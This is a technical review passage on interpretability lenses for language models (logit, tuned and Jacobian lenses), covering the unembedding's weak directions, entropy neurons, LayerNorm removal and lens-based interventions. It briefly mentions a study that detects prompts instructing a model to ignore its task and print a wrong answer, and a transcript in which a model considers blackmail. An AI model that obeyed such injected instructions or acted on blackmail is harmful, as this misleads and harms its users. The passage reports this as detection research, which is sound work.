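Each vᵢ is a direction in the stream, and each uᵢ is a pattern over the vocabulary with one number per token. A component of length 1 along vᵢ moves the logit vector a distance of σᵢ. In the example above, the singular values are 1, 1 and 0, and the third coordinate is the blind direction. Real unembeddings have small singular values instead of exact zeros. If σᵢ is 0.01, a component of length 10 moves the logit vector a distance of only 0.1.

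The lens also misses a direction with a large singular value if that direction raises every logit by the same amount, because softmax cancels the change. Later layers have neither limitation, since they apply their own matrices to the stream and can give large weights to directions that have almost no weight in the unembedding.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that the singular values of GPT-2 small's unembedding drop sharply to near zero around the 755th of 768, which leaves about a dozen directions with almost no direct effect on the logits. The model seems to leave these directions unused, which is surprising because it has only 768 dimensions to distinguish 50,257 tokens.

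The entropy neurons already mentioned, which are in the last block, write almost entirely into this region. They lengthen the stream, so the final LayerNorm shrinks all the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found them by looking for neurons with long output vectors whose effect on the logits hardly varied from token to token. Weight decay penalizes long vectors, so the neurons had to be useful in some other way.

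To test the mechanism, they fixed each neuron's activation at its average value and measured the change in loss, once with the final LayerNorm's divisor allowed to change and once with it held constant. The two results were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for the six entropy neurons. In some cases, only a small fraction of an entropy neuron's effect remained with the divisor held constant.

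One neuron was especially active on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, and during the copy they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average on the original tokens. The entropy of the predictions, which measures how spread out they are, fell by up to 70%. The neuron thus makes the model less confident, which slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents a very large loss when it is confidently wrong. A lens applied before the last block leaves out this effect, so on repeated text its predictions may be more confident than the final output even if both have the same top token.

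Larger models also use the weak directions for attention sinks. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and called the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark". In the 13B model, that is 256 of 5,120 directions. Cancedda had expected these directions to carry information needed over long stretches of text without disturbing the next prediction.

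The experiments pointed to the first token instead. In Llama 2 13B, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very long and almost entirely dark vector at the first token, and later heads put their unused attention there. Removing the dark part of the stream after that layer greatly increased the loss. Cancedda then swapped the filtered parts between different texts at the same position. This scrambles every token except the first, whose stream is identical in all texts. With the swap, the dark directions no longer had a special effect on the loss, but the effect returned when only the first token was filtered.

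With the dark directions left intact, removing the next-weakest ones hurt the model's performance fairly little. Removing 25% of all directions after layer 12 raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74, though this is still about a 31% increase in perplexity. The measurements used 405 English prompts and, as a check, some program code.

The best-documented uses of the blind region are therefore confidence control and attention sinks, not hidden answers like "dog". But Cancedda could not explain everything stored there. From about layer 13 of the 13B model, other tokens that attract a lot of attention also have unusually large dark components, which point in different directions from the first token's. These tokens may also be sinks, or they may have some other function.

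### Models on which the lens fails

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but not on all models with the same basic design. GPT-Neo and BLOOM also add each layer's output to an unnormalised residual stream, yet the standard lens produces little that makes sense at most of their layers.

For GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist proposed in 2021 to keep the last block and delete only those between it and the layer of interest:

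softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(h + F(h)))

F(h) is what the last block writes when it receives h directly. Applying the last block helps if it converts the stream into a form that the unembedding can read. The improvement was only partial. When Belrose and colleagues tested the extended lens on a passage in GPT-Neo 2.7B, it still returned no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32.

The lens fails in another way on OPT 125M, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small. In more than half of the model's layers, it often returns the input token instead of a plausible next token. It does the same on BLOOM 560M, in many cases with very high probability. Text rarely repeats a token immediately, so later layers must remove or outweigh the input token's component in the stream. If the stream contains the input token with strength 5 and the predicted token with strength 3, the lens returns the input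 token until some layer reduces its strength below 3, even though the prediction may have been present for many layers.

Using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding makes this failure possible, because the vector that represents a token at the input also raises that token's logit at the output. *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that in models with separate matrices, the two vectors for each token are largely orthogonal, so a leftover input embedding should not raise its own token's logit much. But a shared matrix does not fully explain the failure, since GPT-2 also has one and its input token is no longer the top prediction after one block.

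Sharing the matrix doesn't generally make early layers easier to read either. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo-1B using the tuned lens, which applies a trained correction at each layer. At the input layer, the KL divergence from the final output was about 9.2 bits with a shared matrix and 7.0 with separate matrices. The paper's explanation is that a shared matrix is suited mostly to producing the output, so the first layers receive less suitable input vectors.

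### Systematic bias

A readout can look sensible on individual texts and still favour the wrong tokens on average. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities for each token over a dataset, did the same with the model's final probabilities, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. Errors that cancel across texts don't affect the result, so it captures only systematic bias.

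In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers, even with the last block kept. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M differ from those of Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits. If a model gave each token in a two-token vocabulary an average probability of 0.5, a 4-bit bias would mean that the lens gave one of them an average probability of about 0.001.

With a bias this large, we can't interpret the sequence of readouts as a rational observer's changing opinion. Such an observer can't expect to revise a probability upwards, because the current estimate should already include any expected revision. If the lens gives a token 0.1% on average and the final output gives it 50%, the direction of the revision is predictable before seeing the text. Much of the apparent change of opinion would then come from the lens.

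Neurons in the last block may contribute to the lens's bias toward common tokens. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found one that suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which offsets the model's tendency to overpredict common tokens. A lens applied before the last block lacks this correction. The unembedding could add to the bias, since its strongest singular direction in Llama 2 largely reflects token frequency. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the ten most common tokens make up most of the top guesses in early layers. These guesses may be a sensible default without context, but they could also come from the lens's bias.

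### Drift with depth

The unembedding is suited to the final layer's residual stream, but the stream's statistics change across layers. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of all pairs of layers in Pythia 12B, using a similarity score that ignores overall scale, so norm growth could not affect the result. After they removed the two outlier dimensions that dominate this model's covariance, similarity fell smoothly with distance between layers, and the final layer often differed sharply from the ones before it.

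Small turns at each layer can add up. If the direction that represents some token turned by 5 degrees per layer, then 10 layers before the end it would be 50 degrees away from the direction the unembedding reads, and the lens would pick up 64% of the component. Eighteen layers before the end, the angle would be 90 degrees and the lens would pick up nothing, although the information would be just as strong.

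A change in covariance between layers isn't enough to show that directions have changed meaning. Covariance also changes when layers add or remove features while the remaining directions keep their meaning, and in that case the lens would still read the shared features correctly. Trained corrections can partly distinguish the two cases, because a linear map can undo a rotation but can't supply a feature that the stream doesn't yet contain.

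### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

The lens also depends on LayerNorm, which divides each token's stream by its standard deviation, and every write to the stream affects that number. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* removes this dependence by replacing the standard deviation with a fixed average. Replacing every LayerNorm at once breaks the model beyond repair, so the researchers replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned the model in between. They also added a training penalty that keeps the final standard deviation similar across positions.

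The fair comparison is with models that received the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. These are the losses on held-out OpenWebText, the kind of text used for fine-tuning:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
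| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

The cost is largest in GPT-2 small, at 0.067 nats, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

In these models, the logits are a fixed linear function of the final stream plus a constant, so the change in the lens readout after a write is exactly that write's direct effect on the logits. In an ordinary model, the change also includes the effect of rescaling everything else in the stream. Researchers often ignore this rescaling and multiply a single write by the unembedding while holding the normalization divisor fixed, a method called direct logit attribution.

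In the cat-and-dog example, direct logit attribution assigns no effect on either logit to the write (0, 0, 2). But subtracting this write from the final stream (1, 3, 2) raises the probability of "dog" from 0.72 to 0.75. For the attention heads of GPT-2 small, the average error of direct logit attribution was 49% of the average true effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. Without LayerNorm, the error was 0%, as it must be mathematically.

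Making the lens exact in this sense doesn't make it better at revealing hidden content. If we replace the divisor in the example with its final value, 2.16, the lens gives "cat" a probability of 0.61 both after the first block and after the second. The write that stores the answer no longer affects the readout at all, because it can't lower the confidence through normalisation.

The fixed divisor also makes the logits depend on the norm of the stream. The divisor suits the norm after the last block, so if the stream grows as it does in the original GPT-2 small, the logits after the first block shrink to about an eighth of what the normal lens would give. Early readouts then look very uncertain just because the stream's norm is small. Comparing them with readouts from the original model would require rescaling each layer separately.

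Attention and the MLPs remain nonlinear without LayerNorm, so the effect of a write on later layers is still hard to predict. The researchers tested this with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing part of the stream with its value from another prompt. On 480 prompts from the name task, the estimates for GPT-2 small were no more accurate without LayerNorm.

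The modified models also behave somewhat differently from the originals. Their entropy neurons lose their effect, and they become overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 0.02 to 0.034. The norm of the first token, which reaches about 3,600 in the original, stayed between roughly 300 and 500. On The Pile, a broader collection of texts, a few sequences pushed the mean loss of the modified GPT-2 XL up to 130, although its median loss was close to the original's. Findings about confidence or the first token in the modified models may not apply to the originals.

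*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) removes the LayerNorms inside the blocks but keeps the final one. Across the four GPT-2 sizes, the resulting models have losses in the same range as those of the models without any LayerNorm. Because the final LayerNorm remains, the usual lens formula applies unchanged and its output does not depend on the length of the residual stream vector, but direct logit attribution is again only approximate.

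## The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens sets the later blocks' contributions to zero. Two newer methods replace those blocks with a linear map. For the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues train the map so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. For the Jacobian lens, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute the map from derivatives, which measure how a small change in the stream would change the model's current or later outputs. This map shows which words a stream vector tends to make the model output, and the two methods often return different words for the same vector.

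### A trained map for each layer

The tuned lens corrects two errors of the logit lens. Adding a constant vector b to the stream before the output step makes up for what later blocks write on every text, such as a steady reduction in the logit of "the". The lens also multiplies the stream by a d × d matrix A, which can undo a rotation or shrink an outlier dimension. For the stream h after a given layer, the readout is

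tuned lens probabilities = softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(A·h + b))

Every layer has its own A and b. Training starts with A as the identity matrix I. With A = I and b = 0, the tuned lens is exactly the logit lens.

Training then adjusts A and b to minimise the KL divergence of the readout from the model's final distribution, while the model's weights stay fixed. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.4, the tuned lens learns to return 0.6 and 0.4, even when the text continues with "Lyon". Training on the actual next token would instead push the lens towards "Lyon". Because the target is the model's distribution, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned.

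Tuned lenses take little compute to train. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million in total, and could train a full set of lenses in under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. In GPT-2 small, A and b have about 590,000 parameters per layer, compared with 38.6 million for a separate unembedding at each layer. Separate unembeddings also took longer to train and often ended with worse perplexity.

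In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX 20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer. It had much less systematic bias in GPT-Neo 2.7B, and it produced plausible predictions in early layers where the logit lens fails. On BLOOM 560M, it reduced perplexity whether or not the readout included the model's last block, so it does more than approximate that block.

A lens trained for one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with only slightly higher loss. In Pythia 12B, the extra loss was larger when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78 between extra loss and similarity). This fits the idea that the stream's directions drift gradually. Moving a lens from a layer with the model's two outlier dimensions to a layer without them also added more loss than moving one the other way.

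Tuned lenses also transfer between related models. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, the transferred lens had a KL divergence at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on conversations the difference was not significant.

### Testing the tuned lens with interventions

A lens can predict the model's output by relying on information that the model ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions that matter most to the tuned lens and then erased them from the model's stream. Erasing a direction means setting the stream's component along it to its average over the dataset. The influence of a direction v on a function f is

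influence(v) = mean of KL(f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased))

With the lens as f, an optimiser finds the most influential direction, then the most influential direction orthogonal to it, and so on. The researchers then measured how much the same directions influenced the model's own output.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction influenced the lens strongly but the model only weakly. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, since erasing even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

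In a second test, the researchers checked whether the lens and the model respond in the same way to changes in the stream. At each layer of Pythia 160M, they replaced the stream's content along the ten most influential directions with content from another text. They then compared the resulting shifts in the lens's and the model's log-probabilities, giving rare tokens less weight. If the replacement shifts the lens's prediction from "cat" towards "dog", for example, the model's output should also shift towards "dog". The responses were more closely aligned at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more aligned for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

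These results are good evidence that the tuned lens reads directions the model uses, but the first test can miss some false dependencies. Suppose two coordinates of the stream, a and b, are equal on every text, the later layers read only a, and some token's final logit is 2a. A lens that computes a + b predicts this logit perfectly, and weight decay favours it over 2a because 1² + 1² is less than 2². The most influential direction for this lens mixes a and b equally, so erasing it removes both. The model's output then changes as much as the lens's, and the test would show perfect agreement even though half of the lens's prediction comes from b, which the later layers don't read.

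### An average of derivatives

The Jacobian lens uses derivatives so that only coordinates with an effect on later layers count. For a given text, the Jacobian here is the d × d matrix that turns a small change in the current stream into the resulting change in the final stream. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t) over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

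Jacobian lens probabilities = softmax(W_U · norm(J·h))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation. Including later positions t′ lets the lens pick up a word the model may say several tokens from now. Averaging over texts is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from its use in one particular text.

The earlier cat-and-dog example shows how J changes the prediction. The second block stores the answer as a 2 in the third coordinate, which has zero weight in the unembedding, so the stream after that block is (1, 0, 2). Suppose the third block always writes 1.5 times the third coordinate into the "dog" coordinate. If we ignore the normalisation of that block's input, J has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1.5) and (0, 0, 1), and J·h is (1, 3, 2). The Jacobian lens returns "dog" with a probability of 0.72, while the logit lens returns "cat" with a probability of 0.68.

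Replacing J with I turns the formula into softmax(W_U · norm(h)), which is the logit lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the two lenses also coincide at the last layer, because nothing remains between the stream and the output step. If we average over all pairs of positions at that layer in a text of S tokens, S of the S(S + 1)/2 pairs have t′ = t and contribute I, and the others contribute zero. The average is therefore 2/(S + 1) times I, and normalisation removes the factor. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation for open models, confirms this value in its code and finds no difference between the two lenses when J is set to I.

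Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens has no constant term, which may be one reason why it predicts the model's output less well.

By default, Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but as few as 10 were enough to outperform the other two lenses in their tests. The computation needs one backward pass per coordinate of the stream, so GPT-2 small needs 768 per batch of text. Results were fairly consistent when they left out effects on future tokens, held attention patterns fixed, or took medians instead of means. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main test model, stopping at the second-to-last layer worked slightly better, because the last block sometimes added noise.

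### The comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the tuned lens often skips intermediate steps and shows the final answer. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars and then give its colour. The top tokens of the Jacobian lens were "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed fragments such as "vah" before 58% of the network's depth, and "Mars" and "red" in later layers. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% onwards and showed "Mars" only at lower ranks.

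For a systematic comparison, they assembled six sets of prompts. Each prompt has a known intermediate word that is neither in the input nor the predicted output. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, the intermediates are 21 and 42. They counted how often each lens ranked the intermediate among its top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for many values of k into one score, which is 1 if the lens always ranks the intermediate first.

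The Jacobian lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations, and substantial on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens scored below both and found almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the researchers applied the lenses at a full stop or a line break, where the next token gives little information about what the model is computing.

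The order was reversed when the lenses were judged by how closely they matched the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens matched it best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens had a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network.

The three lenses also agree with one another to different degrees at different depths:

| Share of depth | Directions assigned to the same token | Readouts |
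|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Logit and tuned lens have a cosine of about 0.9; the Jacobian lens is nearly orthogonal to both | Almost no agreement on the top token |
| 38–58% | The cosine between Jacobian and logit lens climbs from near 0 to about 0.7 | The Jacobian lens begins to find intermediates; the logit lens mostly doesn't |
| 62–92% | Not stated | The Jacobian and logit lenses converge; the tuned lens remains different |
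| Last few layers | All cosines approach 1 | All three return the model's next token |

In the first third of the network, the tuned lens and the logit lens give nearly identical readouts if the tuned lens's bias b is removed. The tuned lens's advantage at these depths therefore comes almost entirely from b, which is the same for every text, so low perplexity in an early layer needn't mean that the layer already contains much of the prediction. The readout still includes h, however, so Gurnee and colleagues' conclusion that the tuned lens ignores its input at these depths is too strong.

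The comparison doesn't show that the tuned lens is bad at predicting the model's output, which is what it is trained to do. In every test prompt the intermediate differs from the output, so a lens that always returned the model's exact prediction would never rank the intermediate first. The dispute is partly about what a readout is for. The criticism still matters when someone uses the tuned lens to follow a chain of reasoning, because seeing "red" at an early layer can look like evidence that the model never worked out "Mars".

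### What averaging keeps and what linear maps miss

An average Jacobian may differ from the Jacobian of every individual text. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show for four open models that its singular values follow a different pattern from those of single texts. They then work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the length of J·v is a product of three factors:

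|J·v| = a(v) × ρ_position(v) × ρ_context(v)

The first factor, a, is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final stream. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistently the effect points the same way at different later positions and in different contexts. The topic of a document should have similar effects at many positions, whereas the effect of a word's part of speech changes quickly from one position to the next.

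Suppose a change along one direction doubles in size by the last layer and has the same effect in every context, so ρ_context is 1 and the product of growth and ρ_context is 2. A change along a second direction grows tenfold, but its effect varies so much between contexts that ρ_context is 0.1 and the product is only 1. J therefore amplifies the first direction more, although a change along the second has a far larger effect on any single text.

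None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along v, so a direction that is prominent in J can account for almost none of the stream's variance. This fits a result from Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a combination of up to 25 Jacobian-lens directions accounts for at most 10% of the variance at any given position.

Ostrow and colleagues tested their account on small transformers that predict an artificial source with several hidden states. Each state moves around a ring, and the researchers set how long it persists and how fast it moves. They could predict from these settings which directions would be strongest in J. They also proposed versions of the lens that pick out effects that alternate from token to token instead of staying constant.

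If stream vectors followed a normal distribution, the average derivative in the Jacobian lens would equal the slope of a least-squares regression, by Stein's lemma. The Jacobian lens would then be a fitted predictor like the tuned lens, except that it would predict the final stream instead of the final probabilities. Other researchers have explained the Jacobian lens this way, but Ostrow and colleagues object that real stream vectors are far from normally distributed, because of their outlier dimensions and massive activations.

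Both lenses apply a linear map before the output step, so they miss information that becomes readable only through a nonlinear combination. Suppose a later MLP writes the product of two coordinates, x and y, into the "dog" coordinate, and x and y are independent and equally often positive and negative. The derivative with respect to x is y, which averages to zero, and no affine map of x and y predicts the product either. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes this limit for attention heads. If a head's write points towards the answer only after a later MLP has processed it, the head gets a low score even when a tuned lens corrects for layer differences.

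The Jacobian lens also has only one direction per vocabulary token, so it shows just part of a word that spans several tokens. When the model considers blackmail in one transcript, the lens shows only "black", and for "photosynthesis" it shows "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second tool, the template lens. They had Claude write short passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 words, averaged the stream at the end of those passages, and adjusted the average for how the stream varies across all words. This lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the answer, and its word list has to be fixed in advance.

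### Using lens directions to change the model

The model may not use a word that appears in a readout. Researchers can test whether it does by editing the stream along the direction that each lens assigns to the word's token. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the direction of the intermediate word on two-step questions, the output changed about twice as much (in KL divergence) with Jacobian-lens directions as with those of the other two lenses. In models of three sizes, swapping one intermediate word's direction for another's also changed the answer to match the new word more often with the Jacobian lens. For example, swapping "spider" for "ant" in this way on a question about the number of legs changes Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

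These directions are effective even though they carry little of the stream's variance. The researchers built a vector for each of many concepts from the model's activations and split it into a combination of 16 Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The combination accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. When they asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, swapping items along the combination brought the new item into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large edit along the remainder. Naming a word favours directions defined by their effect on words, but the gap is still large.

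A first-order method can find the right direction for an edit without finding the right size. In a test with many kinds of facts, swaps at normal strength produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. Normal-strength swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials on countries but in none of the 48 on relations between numbers.

The best direction also depends on the kind of edit. *MicroLens* (2026) distinguishes between pushing the model to output a word and swapping a fact it is using. A push adds the word's direction to the stream at the last token. Logit-lens directions made the target word the top prediction for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards, depending on the task. Jacobian-lens directions reached that level only at layers 22 to 30. At its best layer, the logit-lens push succeeded on every item, while the Jacobian-lens push succeeded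 on at most 7% at the same layer.

According to *MicroLens*, this is because a logit-lens direction passes through the residual connections almost unchanged and raises the word's logit directly, while at the last token there is little reasoning left for a Jacobian-lens direction to influence. The Jacobian lens worked significantly better for swapping facts. In two comparisons, logit-lens swaps at the same layers succeeded on 2% and 16% of items, and random edits of the same size succeeded on at most 1%. A Jacobian-lens swap still fails if the residual stream contains the fact in a form the lens doesn't pick up.

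### When a readout is better than the model's output

A trained lens can also extract information that is missing from the model's own prediction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, on sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 artificial sources. The sources were hidden Markov models, so the researchers could calculate the true probability of each next token. They trained a lens for each layer. For most combinations of model and source, the lens's predictions were closer to the true probabilities than the model's own output was.

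Unlike the lenses of Belrose and colleagues, these were trained to match the true distribution instead of the model's output. During training, such a lens can learn properties of the source that the model has to infer from the sequence. The result therefore shows that the stream contains enough information for a better prediction, but not that the model has made that prediction anywhere. Balcells and colleagues conclude that the output only imperfectly reflects the relevant information in the activations. Some of that information does affect the output, since replacing the part of the stream that tracks the hidden state with unrelated values made the model's predictions much worse.

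Training the lens on the model's output makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models classification tasks with incorrect worked examples in the prompt. The tuned lens was most accurate at an early layer, and its accuracy fell to chance by the last one. An intermediate readout can therefore be more accurate than the final answer even if the lens wasn't trained on correct answers. This doesn't show that the model had the correct answer and rejected it, because the readout also depends on how the lens maps the early stream to a prediction.

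The tuned lens's sequence of readouts can be useful even if no single readout shows what the model uses. Belrose and colleagues used the sequence in Pythia 12B to detect prompts containing an instruction to ignore the task and print a wrong answer. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. However, a simpler detector that used the middle layer's activations directly did at least as well on all but one task.

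### Replications on open models

The evidence for the Jacobian lens comes mainly from large commercial models, but several people have tried it on open ones. *JLence* tested Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. It recorded the rank of "Paris" among all tokens, with 0 as the top rank:

| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens in the middle layers | Layer where the logit lens improves |
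|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2–4 at layers 7–13 | 173–7,962 | About 22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11–61 at layers 8–10 | 50,000–120,000 | About 22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | About 89 at layers 7–8 | 5,000–192,000 | About 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 by layer 25 | 4,000–150,000 | 31 |

The differences are striking, but they come from one prompt, and "Paris" is also the final answer. Models may associate the Eiffel Tower with Paris without first identifying the country. "France" is better evidence of an intermediate step. It ranked between 1 and 3 at layers 25 to 40 of Gemma 2 9B.

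*J-Space* (2026) provides a cleaner example in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. After "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens's top token at layers 22 to 24 was a form of "spider", an intermediate step toward the answer, "eight". The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens was fitted on 616 Wikipedia passages and came from Neuronpedia, a website that has published such lenses for dozens of open models.

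*JLence* also measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the logit lens matched at least as often as the Jacobian lens. In the 7B model, the Jacobian lens matched more often, at 10.7% against 2.7% at layer 19. In Gemma 2 9B, it matched 11% to 14% of the time at layers 19 to 26, compared with 6% to 8% for the logit lens. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, the Jacobian lens was the worst predictor of the output through most of the network. Agreement with the output doesn't show how well a lens finds intermediates.

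The interventions partly replicated. Replacing "France" with "China" in Gemma 2 9B also changed the answers to questions about France's capital, language, continent and currency. But the same edit made the model name Beijing as the capital of Germany, with a probability of 0.72. In Qwen2.5 7B, the answer about Germany remained correct.

One of the main claims about Claude did not replicate in Gemma 2 9B. Gurnee and colleagues report that removing the active Jacobian-lens directions harms multi-step reasoning much more than routine language use. In Gemma, *JLence* found that removing 40 leading directions of this kind lowered reasoning performance by 35.6%, but removing a random subspace of the same size lowered it by 31.8%. A swap from Spanish to French was also less selective in the open models, where it changed both the answer to a question about the text's language and the language in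 which the model continued the text. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it changed only the answer.

*JLence* attributes this failure to model size. But it also used a simpler method of selecting directions than Gurnee and colleagues did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from that of the selection method. Even its smallest model has about twelve times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. *JLence* didn't include the tuned lens in its comparisons.

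### Which lens to use

The logit lens is a reasonable choice for a first look at GPT-2 small because it needs no fitting and gives fairly sensible readouts there. The tuned lens is the better starting point for OPT 125M, BLOOM or GPT-Neo. It is also the best choice for measuring how far an intermediate layer is from the final prediction, and for finding the layer where the top token stops changing. In early layers, comparing the full tuned lens with a bias-only version shows how much of the improvement depends on the text.

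The Jacobian lens has the best evidence in its favour for finding words that a model uses internally but doesn't output, at least in models with several billion parameters. The result for Qwen2.5 1.5B suggests that its advantage may be small in smaller models. It is quick to fit at that size (*JLence* needed about 90 seconds on a laptop), so researchers can test both lenses on prompts whose intermediate steps are known before relying on either.

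Editing along logit-lens directions works better for making the model output a particular word next, while editing along Jacobian-lens directions works better for changing a fact that later layers still have to use. Either kind of edit needs to be compared with a random edit of the same size. Without that control, the 35.6% drop in Gemma 2 9B would have looked like a successful replication.

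## When a model commits to its next token

A lens gives one prediction per layer, so researchers use lenses to find the layer at which a model commits to a token. They define that layer in several ways. Suppose a lens returns the following readouts for one position in a 12-block model whose final prediction is "cat":

| Layer | Top token | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "dog" | KL divergence from the output (nats) |
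|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.53 |
| 2 | the | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3.25 |
| 3 | a | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2.37 |
| 4 | dog | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1.67 |
| 5 | cat | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.44 |
| 6 | dog | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 7 | cat | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 8 | cat | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 9 | cat | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 10 | dog | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 11 | cat | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.002 |
| 12 | cat | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0 |

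The last column counts all tokens other than "cat" and "dog" as a single outcome.

The top token first matches the final one at layer 5. It then changes four more times and is stable only from layer 11, the prediction depth. A threshold on the KL divergence would instead put the commitment at layer 7 (below 0.5 nats) or layer 9 (below 0.1 nats).

A first match can occur by chance, because a lens that returns "the" at every early layer will match whenever the final token is "the". Prediction depth is sensitive to near ties. At layer 10 the readout is almost identical to the output, but "dog" leads by 0.01, which moves the prediction depth from layer 7 to layer 11. A KL threshold handles ties better, but the result depends on the threshold.

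In real models, the layer at which a model appears to commit also depends on the measure. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) uses 30 items to compare three signals of when a model picks one of two answers. The difference in log-probability between the answers' first tokens, read with a logit lens, appeared at a median layer of 4.5. A signal based on the paper's commitment direction appeared at layer 11, and a version restricted to attention appeared at layer 15. The paper concludes that its commitment direction reflects a preference already present at earlier layers.

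### Small models

For models the size of GPT-2 small, the evidence is mostly indirect. In OPT 125M, the logit lens often returns the input token in more than half of the layers. At positions where this happens, prediction depth must fall in the second half of the network, regardless of what the earlier layers have computed, unless the model predicts that the input token will repeat.

In GPT-2 small, the entropy neurons in the last block lower the model's confidence on repeated text, so the KL divergence may stay above a strict threshold until the end even if the top token has been stable for several layers.

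*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a hypothetical 12-layer model that reads "A B C A B". The token "C" enters the top 20 at layer 6 but ranks first only at the final layer, so the commitment layer is 6 or 12 depending on the criterion.

Small models have few layers, which also limits how precisely we can locate the point of commitment. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, *MicroLens* found that the Jacobian lens reads answers one or two layers earlier than the logit lens. In a 12-block model, the same fraction of the depth is less than one layer.

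### A rare word that appears late

The "plasma" example in *interpreting GPT* is a well-known case of late commitment in a larger model. GPT-2 XL correctly repeats the word after a second "when people say", but the word ranks low in the lens readouts until the last few of the 48 blocks. Nostalgebraist found this surprising because a simple rule of continuing any repeated phrase would give the answer. In another, highly repetitive text, the readouts showed the pattern only in the upper half of the network, even after several repetitions.

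Late copying by attention heads would explain the "plasma" readouts, but the word may also arrive earlier in a form that the unembedding can't decode. To distinguish these explanations, we could run a second prompt with another rare word, such as "magma", in place of "plasma", and copy its final-position stream at layer 30 into the first run. If the model then predicts "magma", the word's identity had already reached the final position by that layer. If it still predicts "plasma", the stream at layer 30 may have contained only information about where to find the word, and later heads copied it from the first prompt.

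### Prediction depth and training time

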